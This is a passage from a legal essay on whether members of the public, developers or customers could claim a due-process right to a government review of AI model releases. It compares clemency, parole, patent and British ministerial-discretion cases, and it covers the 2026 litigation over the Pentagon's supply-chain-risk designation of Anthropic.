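*Olim* leaves the *Accardi* rule in place, so a federal agency must still follow its own regulations until it repeals them.

### "Shall arrest"

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), where county social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, the Supreme Court held that the due process guarantee does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence. After *DeShaney*, victims whom officials had failed to protect needed another basis for a claim. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), Jessica Gonzales argued that Colorado had given her a property interest in police enforcement.

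Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. According to her complaint, he took their three daughters from outside her house in the early evening of June 22, 1999. She called the police at about 7:30 p.m. and showed the officers the order. They told her to wait until 10 p.m., and when she called again they told her to wait until midnight. At 12:50 a.m. she went to the police station, where an officer took a report and then went to dinner. Her husband arrived at the station at 3:20 a.m. and opened fire. The police shot him dead. In his truck they found the bodies of the three girls, whom he had already murdered.

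Colorado law said that an officer "shall arrest" a person who violates a restraining order, or seek a warrant if an arrest is impractical. Seven justices nevertheless held that Gonzales had no property interest in enforcement. Scalia's majority opinion gives three reasons, and each would also count against a person demanding an AI review:

- Colorado had not made enforcement truly mandatory, given the long tradition of police discretion.
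- Even a mandatory duty would not necessarily belong to Gonzales. Legislatures often impose duties on officials for the good of the public, and the statute did not say that a protected person could demand an arrest.
- Even an entitlement to enforcement might not be property, since it has no ascertainable monetary value. If the police could comply by seeking a warrant, which a judge might refuse, she would be entitled only to a procedure.

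Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, replied that Colorado and other states had passed these laws because the police kept ignoring domestic violence, so the legislature meant to end the tradition of discretion. The order also identified the people it protected. If Gonzales had hired a private security firm to protect her family, Stevens wrote, she would have had a property interest in its services, and he saw no reason to treat the state's promise differently. He thought due process required only that an officer listen to her and apply the statute's criteria in good faith, which is close to a duty to consider.

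Stevens better explains why Colorado passed the law. But his argument would not help most people who want an AI review, because it depends on a court order that named Gonzales and her children. A statute requiring an agency to test frontier models would protect the whole population, so the agency's duty would look much more like one owed to the public at large.

### When the government restricts what someone already has

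Claimants do far better when the government takes something from them. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies in 2012 to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases for national security risks, objected. President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. The statute gave the President wide discretion and barred courts from reviewing his decision.

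In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had still violated due process. Ralls owned the companies under state law, so its property interest did not depend on how much discretion the President had. The bar on judicial review did not clearly cover a complaint about procedure. The government therefore owed Ralls notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The court did not question the President's judgement that the purchase was dangerous.

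In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) applied similar requirements to a company that had lost eligibility rather than property. The Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot receive certain government contracts. The D.C. Circuit relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to a reputation becomes a loss of liberty if the government also removes a legal right. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted, because losing the right to be considered on the same terms as everyone else was enough.

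The statute did not mention notice, but the court held that the Constitution required it before the Pentagon finalised the listing. Officials could postpone notice only by showing a particular need, and a general appeal to national security was not enough. The ruling guaranteed a procedure but no particular result. The Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June 2026, two months before the ruling.

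The "right to be considered" in *Hesai* is much narrower than wording B, although the two sound similar. It protects a company from exclusion but does not oblige any official to read its bid.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests these rules on an AI developer. The Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's model, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It then demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

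Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. Beck (2026) reported in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* that the company challenged the designation in two courts on March 9. It told both that it had had no chance to answer the accusation. Mongan, Dunbar and colleagues (2026) say in *Brief of Petitioner* that Anthropic received the determination under one of the statutes only on March 19, ten days after it sued.

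In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on due process and most of its other claims. Lin first found a protected liberty interest because the government had labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue as proof that the label had not harmed it, but that growth came after Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest in its existing contracts.

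At the second step, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The Pentagon's four-page justification relied mainly on the idea that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A reply from the company could have corrected the mistake, and courts applying the *Mathews* test consider whether more process would prevent such errors. The government had not shown that the matter was urgent, and it could not credibly cite secrecy after filing the whole record on the public docket. Lin accepted that the government could lawfully make other designations under the same statute without warning, for instance in an emergency.

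The second court disagreed about the other designation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's challenges. This statute ordinarily requires notice before a designation, but an agency head may delay it when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Katsas held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic that it was excluded and why, and then giving it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

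Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute covers hostile or deceptive manipulation of a product, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract terms. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat".

The two rulings conflict partly because they involved different statutes and partly because the courts disagreed about how urgent the matter was. Lin's view of the urgency is more persuasive. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it could probably have waited a week for a reply. The best counterargument is that it wanted to immediately stop contractors from building Claude into new systems, while replacing it in old ones would take time.

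Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the petition accuses the panel of departing from the circuit's due process precedents. It also says the panel excused procedural shortfalls because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. In *Hesai*, five weeks before the panel's decision, Garcia had refused to assume that the lack of a hearing made no difference.

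The government opposed Anthropic's request for rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the panel upheld remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

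### Who could demand a hearing over an AI release?

A developer has a good claim if the federal government blocks a release. The developer owns the model and may have contracts to supply it, and no federal statute currently requires approval before release. Under *Ralls*, the officials' discretion over whether to intervene would not defeat the claim. The developer could demand notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, normally before the order took effect. The government would argue urgency, as it did against Anthropic and surely would have done over the June export controls if anyone had challenged them on due process grounds.

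Congress could weaken that claim by requiring approval for every release and saying only that an agency "may" grant it. A developer applying for its first approval would then be in a position similar to Roth's when he sought a second year. It could still argue that it owned the model before it applied, but it would have a stronger claim if the statute set out the requirements a model had to meet for approval.

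A bad review alone would not trigger due process protection. If an agency published a report calling a model dangerous but restricted nothing, the report would harm only the developer's reputation, and the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that reputation alone is not a protected interest. The developer would have to show that it also lost a legal right, or that the stigma broadly shut it out of its business.

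Customers have a weaker claim than developers. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped funding care at a nursing home, and residents who would have to move asked for a hearing. The Court held that they had no right to one because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. A company like Legion LegalTech, which lost access to Anthropic's models in June, would lose for the same reason.

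A member of the public who wants the government to review a model has no protected interest under current law. The government has taken nothing from this person, *DeShaney* rules out a general right to protection, and no statute promises a review. Even if Congress enacted wording C, *Castle Rock* and *Olim* would be obstacles to a claim. To have a realistic chance of creating an entitlement, Congress would need to identify the people whom the review protects, let them demand it, and require the agency to block any model that fails. A hospital whose systems a model could attack might then have a claim that its neighbours did not.

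## What do clemency and discretionary appeals show about a right to be considered?

No statute of that kind exists, so a member of the public who wants the government to examine a frontier model can only ask. Prisoners who apply for clemency, which is a pardon or a lighter sentence, are in much the same position, because the president, governor or board that receives the application is free to refuse it. So is the US Supreme Court when a litigant asks it to hear one more appeal. Judges have therefore often had to decide whether people who may make a request also have a right to have it considered. Wording B (the Panel will consider whether to review each release) contains only a duty to consider.

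### A three-in-four chance of mercy

In 1964, a Connecticut court sentenced David Dumschat to life in prison for murder. He could not get parole until December 1983 unless the state's Board of Pardons shortened his minimum term. The statute let the Board do this but set no criteria or procedure. Dumschat applied several times, and the Board turned him down each time without explanation. In 1976, he sued for a declaration that the Board owed him written reasons.

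His best evidence was testimony from the chairman of the state's parole board that at least 75% of life prisoners received some favourable action from the Board of Pardons before they had served their minimum terms, and that nearly all of them soon got parole. Courts later described this as the Board granting three quarters of applications. But the testimony was about prisoners, who could apply repeatedly, so any single application probably had a lower chance of success.

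The trial court held that this practice entitled life prisoners to reasons. On the day the court entered judgment, the Board released Dumschat and then asked the court to dismiss the case as moot. The judge avoided dismissal by letting three other prisoners join the case. The appeals court conceded that the statute offered only a "mere hope", but thought that the overwhelming likelihood of success had created a protected interest. It told the trial judge to work out how many years a prisoner had to serve before the probability was high enough to create that interest.

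Seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a prisoner's expectation of clemency is "simply a unilateral hope", however often the Board has granted it to others. An entitlement has to come from statutes or other rules that define the Board's obligations. Since the Board did not have to act on any particular grounds, nobody could require it to explain its grounds. The prisoners had no rights "beyond the right to seek commutation". The Court reasoned similarly in *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024), about an agency that had consistently revoked visa approvals after finding a sham marriage.

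Justice William Brennan joined the majority but thought the prisoners could have won by showing that definite criteria guided the Board, whether the proof came from a statute, the Board's practice or a mutual understanding. The Board may well have followed an unwritten rule. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, the prisoners' lawyer, Stephen Wizner, explained that under the old sentencing law, life prisoners got no benefit from their good-behaviour credit until they had served 20 years. He thought the Board was giving them that benefit earlier because other prisoners already had it. Under Brennan's test, proof of that rule would have helped the prisoners more than the percentage did.

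Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with Justice Thurgood Marshall, argued that commutation was a routine step in deciding how long a murderer stayed in prison. The judge imposed a life sentence, the Board of Pardons shortened it, and the parole board released the prisoner. Stevens would have required the Board of Pardons to give brief reasons, partly to help ensure that it treated similar prisoners alike.

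Stevens described Connecticut's system accurately, but if the right to reasons depends on how often the Board grants relief, the Board could escape its duty to give them by granting relief less often. When a justice asked what would happen if the Board started granting relief to only 20 or 30 percent of life prisoners, Wizner accepted that the case would be different and that the Board was free to do this.

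Connecticut's later history shows how quickly such a practice can change. Lyons (2023) reports in *Connecticut Governor Scrambles Pardons Board and Halts Clemency* that the state's board stopped accepting applications for two years. It granted no commutations in 2020, one in 2021 and 71 in 2022. Republican lawmakers protested, Governor Ned Lamont replaced the board's chair in April 2023, and within days the new chair suspended all commutation hearings.

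### How little counts as consideration

At the oral argument in *Dumschat*, the state's lawyer, Stephen O'Neill, said that after the Board's hearings, someone read out the names of the prisoners who had appeared, pausing after each one. If no member wanted to discuss a name, the application failed. O'Neill replied, "That is consideration," when a justice asked whether this meant that nobody had considered the prisoner for a pardon.

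His answer is easier to defend than it sounds, because the members had just heard from the prisoners, up to 60 in a day according to Wizner. A safety committee might have heard nothing beforehand, but under wording B it could still read out a list of forthcoming models, pause after each name and claim to have considered them all.

Wizner conceded even this much for boards with a less generous record. A justice described a board that met every six months and considered only applicants whose names a member had put on a list. Everyone else "simply never would be considered". Wizner said the Constitution would allow such a board.

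### "Shall order his release unless"

Two years before *Dumschat*, Nebraska prisoners seeking parole had done better because their statute was more specific. It provided that the parole board "shall order" an eligible prisoner's release "unless" it found one of four reasons to wait, such as a substantial risk that the prisoner would break the conditions of parole. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), Burger accepted that this wording created an expectation of release that deserved some constitutional protection. He stressed that the mere possibility of parole would not have been enough, and quoted Judge Henry Friendly on the difference between "losing what one has and not getting what one wants".

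The prisoners gained little from this. The lower courts had ordered formal hearings and a full account of the evidence behind each refusal, but the Supreme Court held that Nebraska already did enough by interviewing each prisoner and explaining where he fell short.

*Greenholtz* is still useful for anyone drafting a review law because the four reasons for denying parole called for predictions and opinions. The Court reached a similar result in *Board of Pardons v. Allen* (1987), according to FindLaw's summary. Montana's statute required parole "when" the board made certain findings, and the Court held that the statute created a protected interest even though the decision was subjective and the board had very broad discretion. An agency must also make predictions to judge whether an AI model is dangerous, but a statute could still entitle a developer to approval unless the agency found one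 of several listed dangers.

### Does a condemned prisoner have a right to be considered?

Under Ohio's clemency law, when an execution approached, the state's parole authority had to hold a hearing, finish its review and make a recommendation, but the governor had full discretion over whether to follow it. Eugene Woodard, whom an Ohio court had sentenced to death for a murder during a carjacking, argued that the procedure was unfair. He had received three days' notice of an optional interview, which his lawyer could not attend, and ten days' notice of the hearing.

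In *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for himself and three other justices, rejected the claim. He reasoned that the compulsory hearing created no entitlement because the governor kept his discretion. Clemency, he wrote, is a matter of grace and lets the executive consider factors that the courts did not. In his view, a prisoner who is denied it is no worse off than before. Woodard also argued that the application process should be treated separately from the governor's decision. Rehnquist, citing *Olim v. Wakinekona*, replied that nobody has a protected interest in process itself.

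Justice O'Connor (1998), writing for herself and the three remaining justices who voted against Woodard's claim, thought this went too far. She reasoned that a prisoner under a death sentence is still alive and has an interest in his life, so "some minimal procedural safeguards apply". A court might step in, for example, if a state official flipped a coin to decide whether to grant clemency, or if a state arbitrarily denied a prisoner any access to the process. Ohio had done neither, and O'Connor found the notice and the interview sufficient.

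Stevens would have sent the case back to the trial court. He pointed out that under Rehnquist's reasoning, even a clemency decision obtained by bribery would satisfy due process. His vote and the four for O'Connor's opinion made a majority for the view that due process applies to clemency in capital cases.

O'Connor's first example is a decision made without any thought, and her second is a refusal to receive the request. Ruling out both comes close to recognizing a minimal right to be considered, though that right would not reach far beyond her examples. Clayton, in *Vindicating the Right to Be Heard*, found in 2021 that the federal appeals courts had uniformly rejected complaints that a state's clemency procedures were inadequate. They disagreed only about officials who actively obstruct an application, for instance by threatening employees who offer to testify for the prisoner. The Ninth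 Circuit had held that such interference violates due process, and the Eleventh Circuit had held that it does not. Clayton argues that the Ninth Circuit is right, because a prisoner who complains of interference is asking only for the chance to use the existing procedure, not for a new one.

Prisoners who do not face execution seem to lack even this protection. Donald Jackson's case in Indiana closely resembled O'Connor's second example. The prison system's policy required the warden to forward clemency petitions to the state's parole board, but the warden rejected Jackson's first petition himself. More than a year after Jackson submitted a second petition, the prison had not confirmed forwarding it. In *Donald Jackson v. Robert Carter* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit agreed that Indiana law gave him a right to petition, but it dismissed his federal claim because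 he was not entitled to clemency and therefore had an interest only in the process.

O'Connor relied on the life interest of one identifiable person whom the state itself was about to kill. People who fear that somebody will misuse an AI model are not in that position.

### A governor who did not decide

Illinois law contains a more explicit duty to decide than Connecticut law does. Under *730 ILCS 5/3-3-13*, a board hears each clemency application and sends the governor a confidential recommendation, and the governor then "shall decide each application". In 2005, about 1,100 petitions were waiting for Governor Rod Blagojevich. His senior counsel told reporters that the law set no deadline for an answer, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds await ruling on clemency requests*.

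Stephanie Bowens and eight other clemency applicants sued for an order requiring Illinois Governor Blagojevich to grant or deny their petitions. Prison Legal News' *Illinois Governor's Failure to Act on Clemency Petitions Not Actionable* describes both rulings in the case. In 2008, a federal trial judge agreed with the applicants that "shall decide" required the governor to make a decision, and inferred that he had to make it within a reasonable time. While the state appealed, Blagojevich granted one of the nine petitions and denied the other eight.

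The Seventh Circuit reversed in *Bowens v. Quinn* (2009). It held that because nobody in Illinois is entitled to a pardon, a petitioner could not complain of losing one without due process. It also read the statute as merely describing the sequence of steps in a clemency case, so the governor had no duty to act promptly or at all. The judges had "no idea" what a reasonable time would be, since this would depend on how many petitions arrived each year, and they wondered what sanction a court could impose on a governor who was late.

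Read alone, the statute supports the trial judge, because "shall decide each application" seems to mean little if the governor may leave applications undecided. But Judge Posner began the appeals court's opinion with the Illinois constitution, which lets the governor grant pardons "on such terms as he thinks proper" and lets the legislature regulate only how people apply. A legislature that tried to impose a deadline might therefore have exceeded its authority. The statute also disclaims any intention to limit the governor's power.

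That reason does not extend to a federal agency, which gets its powers from Congress and must meet any deadline Congress sets. The applicants in *Bowens* also had to rely on the federal Constitution, whereas someone waiting for a federal agency's decision can use the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts sometimes order such agencies to answer, as in *In re American Rivers*. If Congress ordered an agency to "decide each application" for a model review, the agency probably could not ignore applications as Blagojevich did.

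The petitions in Illinois moved forward after the state senate removed Blagojevich from office in January 2009 and Pat Quinn replaced him. By that November, Quinn had acted on 361 petitions from a backlog of nearly 2,500, according to the State of Illinois' *Governor Pat Quinn Takes Clemency Action* (2009). A legislator tried to prevent another such delay with the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3192* (2011), which would have given governors one year to decide, but the statute still contains no such deadline. The US Supreme Court expects people to use political remedies like these against a reluctant executive. In *Cavazos v. Smith* (2011), which Election Law Blog quotes, it said that excessive generosity or stinginess with clemency calls for "political correctives, not judicial intervention".

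### Mercy in the Commonwealth and India

In British law, mercy is a prerogative, a power the Crown holds without needing a statute. Clayton notes that it survives in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where ministers now exercise it in practice.

Courts once declined to review clemency decisions at all. In *de Freitas v Benny* (1975), a condemned prisoner in Trinidad complained that he could not see the material before the committee that advised on reprieves. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, rejected the complaint. Lord Diplock took a view close to that of Burger and Rehnquist, writing, "Mercy is not the subject of legal rights. It begins where legal rights end."

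The English High Court departed from this view in *Ex parte Bentley* (1993). Britain had hanged Derek Bentley, aged 19, in 1953 for the murder of a policeman. A 16-year-old accomplice, too young for the death penalty, had fired the shot. Bentley's sister campaigned for decades for a posthumous pardon. In 1992, the Home Secretary refused one because his policy was to pardon only people who were both morally and technically innocent. The court held that the Home Secretary had made a legal mistake by failing to consider a lesser pardon, which would recognise that Bentley should not have been hanged but would not declare him innocent. It made no order but invited the minister to reconsider, and Bentley received a partial pardon within weeks.

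The judges in *Bentley* identified an option that the minister had overlooked and asked him to consider it, without saying that anyone deserved mercy. A court could supervise wording B in the same way, for instance by telling an agency that it had wrongly assumed it could only review a model in full or not at all.

In *Lewis v Attorney-General of Jamaica* (2000), the Privy Council in London held by four votes to one that courts could not review the merits of a decision on mercy but could insist on a fair procedure. Jamaica's constitution required a report on every death sentence to go to a local body, also called the Privy Council, which advised on mercy. Six prisoners had complained about how that body handled their cases. The London judges held that a prisoner should know when the body would meet, be able to make representations and normally see the documents it would use. The body also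 had to consider the findings of an international human rights commission if the prisoner had complained to one. Lord Hoffmann dissented, mainly because the London court had decided the opposite only a few years before.

*Lewis* and *Woodard*, decided two years apart, concern nearly the same complaint. American judges first ask whether the prisoner has a protected interest, and in a clemency case the executive's discretion usually prevents one. The judges in *Lewis* began with how much depended on the decision and asked what fairness required. Their method is better suited to a right to be considered, because it doesn't make the right to a fair procedure depend on a right to the result. But they were dealing with executions, under a constitution that already required someone to consider each case, so they did not have to decide whether a court could create that duty where the text excluded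 it, as some Australian statutes expressly do.

In *Shatrughan Chauhan v Union of India* (2014), India's Supreme Court heard the cases of fifteen prisoners facing execution, most of whom had waited years before the President rejected their petitions for mercy. The Court described the power of mercy as a constitutional responsibility rather than a matter of grace. It held that long, unexplained delay violated the prisoners' right to life, and commuted all fifteen sentences to life imprisonment, a few of them because of mental illness.

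Like the Seventh Circuit in *Bowens*, the Indian court declined to say how many months a decision should take. It responded to delay by taking away the state's power to carry out the sentence rather than ordering the President to decide sooner, which avoided the problem of sanctions. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that a developer may not release a model until the reviewer has decided whether to examine it. A court would need a statute to impose that rule on a private company, since the Indian judges were restraining the same government that had caused the delay.

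### Appeals that a court or agency may decline

During the argument in *Dumschat*, a justice compared the Board's silence to the Supreme Court's practice of refusing appeals without giving reasons. Most litigants who want the Court to hear a case must petition for a writ of certiorari. Under the Court's Rule 10, this review is "not a matter of right, but of judicial discretion", and the Court grants it only for compelling reasons. The rule lists examples, such as a conflict between two federal appeals courts, but they do not limit the Court's discretion.

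The Supreme Court receives several thousand petitions each year and hears roughly 60 cases. The Chief Justice circulates a list of petitions worth discussing, and any justice may add to it. The Court denies the rest without discussion. This process closely resembles that of the imaginary pardon board that Wizner accepted as constitutional, except that at the Court a law clerk reads each petition. If the Court denies a petition, the litigant can ask it to reconsider but cannot appeal to anyone else.

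Few people regard this as a scandal, because almost every petitioner has already had a trial and at least one appeal, and certiorari is an optional review on top of those compulsory ones. Under wording A (the Panel may review any release), the Panel's review may be the only independent examination a model gets, so the Court's practice is weak support for leaving that review optional.

Patent law offers a better comparison, because there an outsider asks an agency to examine something that belongs to someone else. Since 2012, a company that thinks a competitor's patent is invalid has been able to petition the Patent Office for inter partes review, in which specialist judges at the agency examine the patent again. The Office may start a review only if the challenger has a reasonable chance of success, and even then it may decline. But it must decide whether to start one within three months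 of a set point in the proceedings and notify the parties in writing. This is wording B with a deadline and a written record added. The statute also makes the decision whether to start a review "final and nonappealable".

*In re Motorola Solutions* (2025), a case from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, concerns a promise about how the Office would use this discretion. The Office sometimes refuses a petition because a court is already hearing a dispute over the same patent. In a 2022 memorandum, it said it would not do so if the challenger promised not to make in court any argument it could have made before the Office. Motorola made that promise when it challenged Stellar's patents, and the Office began the reviews. In February 2025, under new leadership, the Office withdrew the memorandum. The acting director then cancelled Motorola's reviews because of the lawsuit over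 the same patents.

Motorola argued that the Office had violated due process by changing the policy after Motorola had relied on it. The Federal Circuit refused to intervene. It could consider a serious constitutional claim despite the bar on appeals, but it found none because Motorola had no protected interest in having the Office apply the memorandum. The statute left the decision to the director, and a policy the director could withdraw did not limit that discretion. Motorola could still challenge the patents in court.

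The ruling follows naturally from *Dumschat*, but Motorola's facts were more sympathetic. Dumschat had only a statistic, while Motorola had a written policy, had complied with it and had seen the reviews begin. If that was not enough, an AI testing agency's published guidance on which models it will test probably gives outsiders no constitutional protection either, even if the agency withdraws the guidance halfway through testing a model.

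### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like wording A, clemency provisions grant a power, give no criteria for using it and leave the holder free to refuse. These features mattered most to the American courts. Officials who write clemency procedures also tend to protect that freedom. The Washington Clemency and Pardons Board (2025) publishes detailed procedures but may waive any of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Legal Authority Governing Executive Clemency*, the federal rules are advisory and create no enforceable rights for applicants, much like Executive Order 14409.

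The reasons for leaving clemency to discretion apply less well to AI safety reviews. Clemency exists partly to deal with cases that general rules handle badly, so a list of criteria could defeat its purpose. A rule about which models to examine would not undermine a safety review in this way.

Silence also has different effects in clemency and AI review. If a pardon board does nothing, the prisoner continues to serve a sentence that a court imposed after a trial. Rehnquist relied on this when he wrote that a prisoner who fails to get clemency is no worse off. Under wording A, the developer may release a model that no independent body has examined if the reviewer does nothing, and the people it endangers may be considerably worse off.

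The largest difference is that a prisoner asks for a benefit for himself, whereas a safety review mainly protects other people. This weakens those people's legal position. In January 2005, the Missionary Society of Connecticut, which opposed the death penalty, asked Connecticut's pardons board to hold a hearing for Michael Ross, whose execution was three weeks away. The board replied that it considered applications only from eligible prisoners and their lawyers. Chief Justice Sullivan (2005) upheld the dismissal of the Society's lawsuit in *Missionary Society v. Board of Pardons & Paroles*. No law required the board to consider any particular prisoner, and the statute on appeals from state agencies excluded the board's hearings. Unlike Dumschat, the Society had no right to apply. Members of the public have no such right under Order 14409 either, because it lets only the developer ask whether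 its model is covered.

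## How do British and Australian courts treat powers that ministers decline to use?

British judges have gone further than American judges in requiring officials to consider requests, even when the officials remain free to refuse them. They developed this duty partly in cases about statutory powers to open an inquiry, which are much like an agency's power to review AI models. Australian judges started from similar principles, but Australia's Parliament found statutory wording that removes the duty.

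### When a power carries a duty

In *Julius v. Lord Bishop of Oxford* (1880), Frederick Julius, a parishioner, complained that the rector of Clewer was using unauthorised rituals and vestments. The Church Discipline Act 1840 provided that it "shall be lawful" for the bishop to set up a commission of inquiry "on the application of any party complaining". The bishop declined. Julius won an order compelling him to act, but lost on appeal and again in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

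Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, treated these words as permissive, but found several older cases in which a permissive power had carried a duty to use it. Under one law, the Chancellor "may grant" a bankruptcy commission, and the court held that he had to grant it to creditors who would otherwise have suffered. Under another, churchwardens "may make a rate", a local tax, and they had to make one to repay constables for their expenses. Cairns explained that in cases like these, Parliament had pointed out particular people and defined the conditions on which they could call for the power to be used.

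"Any party" in the Church Discipline Act covered every subject of the Queen, including people who had never been to the parish, or even to England. If all of them could force an inquiry, the bishop would have to pursue trivial charges and charges he knew to be unfounded, and the costs might ruin an innocent clergyman. Cairns thought Julius might have had an argument if the Act had singled out people with a personal interest, such as churchwardens, and set conditions about costs. Lord Penzance added that a power does not become a duty just because it serves the public, since presumably every power in a public Act is meant to do that.

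A power to review AI models benefits the whole population, so under *Julius* it would probably not become a duty. Cairns also held that, because the bishop had a discretion, the judges had no right to examine how he had used it. Later judges abandoned that second conclusion.

### The milk producers' complaint

The clearest example of a court reviewing a minister's refusal to use a power is the House of Lords' decision in *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food and Others* (1968), a case about the price of milk. Farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to the Milk Marketing Board, which set a price for each of eleven regions. Producers in the south-east received 1.19 pence a gallon more than those in the far west. The south-eastern producers wanted a gap of about three and a half pence, because the Board had fixed the difference many years earlier, when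 transport cost much less. But the Board had a fixed sum to share out, and most of its members represented regions that would lose money from the change. After about ten years of failing to persuade the Board, the south-eastern producers turned to the minister.

Under section 19 of the Agricultural Marketing Act 1958, a committee of investigation had to consider a complaint like theirs "if the Minister in any case so directs". If the committee found that the Board was acting against both the complainants' interests and the public interest, the minister could overrule the Board, but he did not have to. He refused to refer the complaint. His office replied that the complaint raised wide issues and that producers should settle it through the industry's own machinery. In a later letter, his office claimed that he had an "unfettered discretion", though officials had explained in an earlier one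 that he would be expected to act on the committee's findings if it upheld the complaint.

Lord Reid rejected the producers' main argument, that the minister had to refer every genuine and substantial complaint. The minister could refuse a complaint that was frivolous, better suited to arbitration, or a repeat of one the committee had already rejected. But Reid did not accept that the minister was therefore free to refuse any complaint. He reasoned that Parliament had granted the discretion so that the minister would use it "to promote the policy and objects of the Act", and that judges determine those objects as a question of law.

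To find them, Reid looked at why the committee existed. Parliament had forced producers to sell their goods in a way that many of them disliked, and had put the majority in charge of the scheme. It added the committee to protect consumers and any minority of producers who were outvoted. A minister who refused to investigate a substantial complaint from such a minority was disabling that safeguard.

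The minister's reasons for refusing failed on this reading of the Act. The breadth of the issues did not justify refusing, because the Act allowed him to amend or even revoke a whole scheme after a report, and no other procedure could deal with questions of that size. He also could not rely on the industry's right to govern itself, because that right depended on the Board respecting the public interest, and the producers alleged that it had not. Wanting to avoid a report that might embarrass him would "plainly be a bad reason". Reid thought a court could conclude from the circumstances that a refusal frustrated the Act, even if the minister gave no reasons.

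The House of Lords ordered the minister to consider the complaint "according to law". It did not order him to refer it to the committee or to raise the price of milk. According to Hansard (1968), the official record of debates, the minister, Fred Peart, told Parliament eight days later that he was directing the committee to consider the complaint. The committee upheld it, but the minister then declined to change the prices, as the Act allowed.

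Lord Morris, dissenting, thought the producers were entitled only to have the minister consider their complaint and decide whether to refer it. He pointed out that Parliament had written "shall refer" elsewhere in the same Act when it wanted to impose a duty. He also warned that a court should not act as a court of appeal from a minister's judgement.

Reid has the better argument on this Act, because the complaints procedure would have been of little use if a minister could close it to avoid an awkward report. But his method depends on how clear a statute's purpose is. An AI statute might aim both to protect the public and to speed up innovation, and a minister who declined a review could usually claim to be serving one of those aims. A claimant could still argue from the statute's general purpose, whereas the prisoners in *Heckler v. Chaney* lost because there were no specific guidelines.

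### Keeping the question open

The milk producers had made a specific request to the minister, whereas no Act invited anyone to request the use of the power in the *Fire Brigades Union* case (1995). A 1988 statute set out rules for compensating victims of violent crime, to take effect on whatever day the Home Secretary "may" appoint. Successive Home Secretaries had appointed no day by 1993, when the government announced that it would not bring the rules into force and would instead pay victims under a cheaper, non-statutory scheme. Several trade unions, whose members risked violence at work, challenged the decision in court.

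The House of Lords ruled for the unions by three votes to two. The majority held that the Home Secretary had no enforceable duty to bring the rules into force on any particular day. But as long as Parliament left them on the statute book, he had a continuing duty to consider whether to do so, and he could not give up that choice by setting up a scheme inconsistent with them. The two dissenting judges thought Parliament, rather than the courts, should deal with a minister who did this.

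On this reasoning, an agency with a statutory power to review models could not announce that it would never use the power, but it could put off using it for years if it kept the question open. The Home Secretaries before 1993 had done this, and the majority did not hold that their delay alone was unlawful.

A related rule stops officials from refusing a whole class of requests without listening to individual applicants. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a minister could pay grants towards industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that officials who handle many applications may adopt a firm policy as long as they will listen to anyone with something new to say. An agency could therefore decline to review models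 below a certain size, but it would have to consider a letter explaining why one small model was unusually dangerous.

### A promise of an inquiry

Padfield's claim was based on an Act. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a claimant can instead rely on a public body's clear promise or settled practice. The leading recent case concerns a promise to hold an inquiry.

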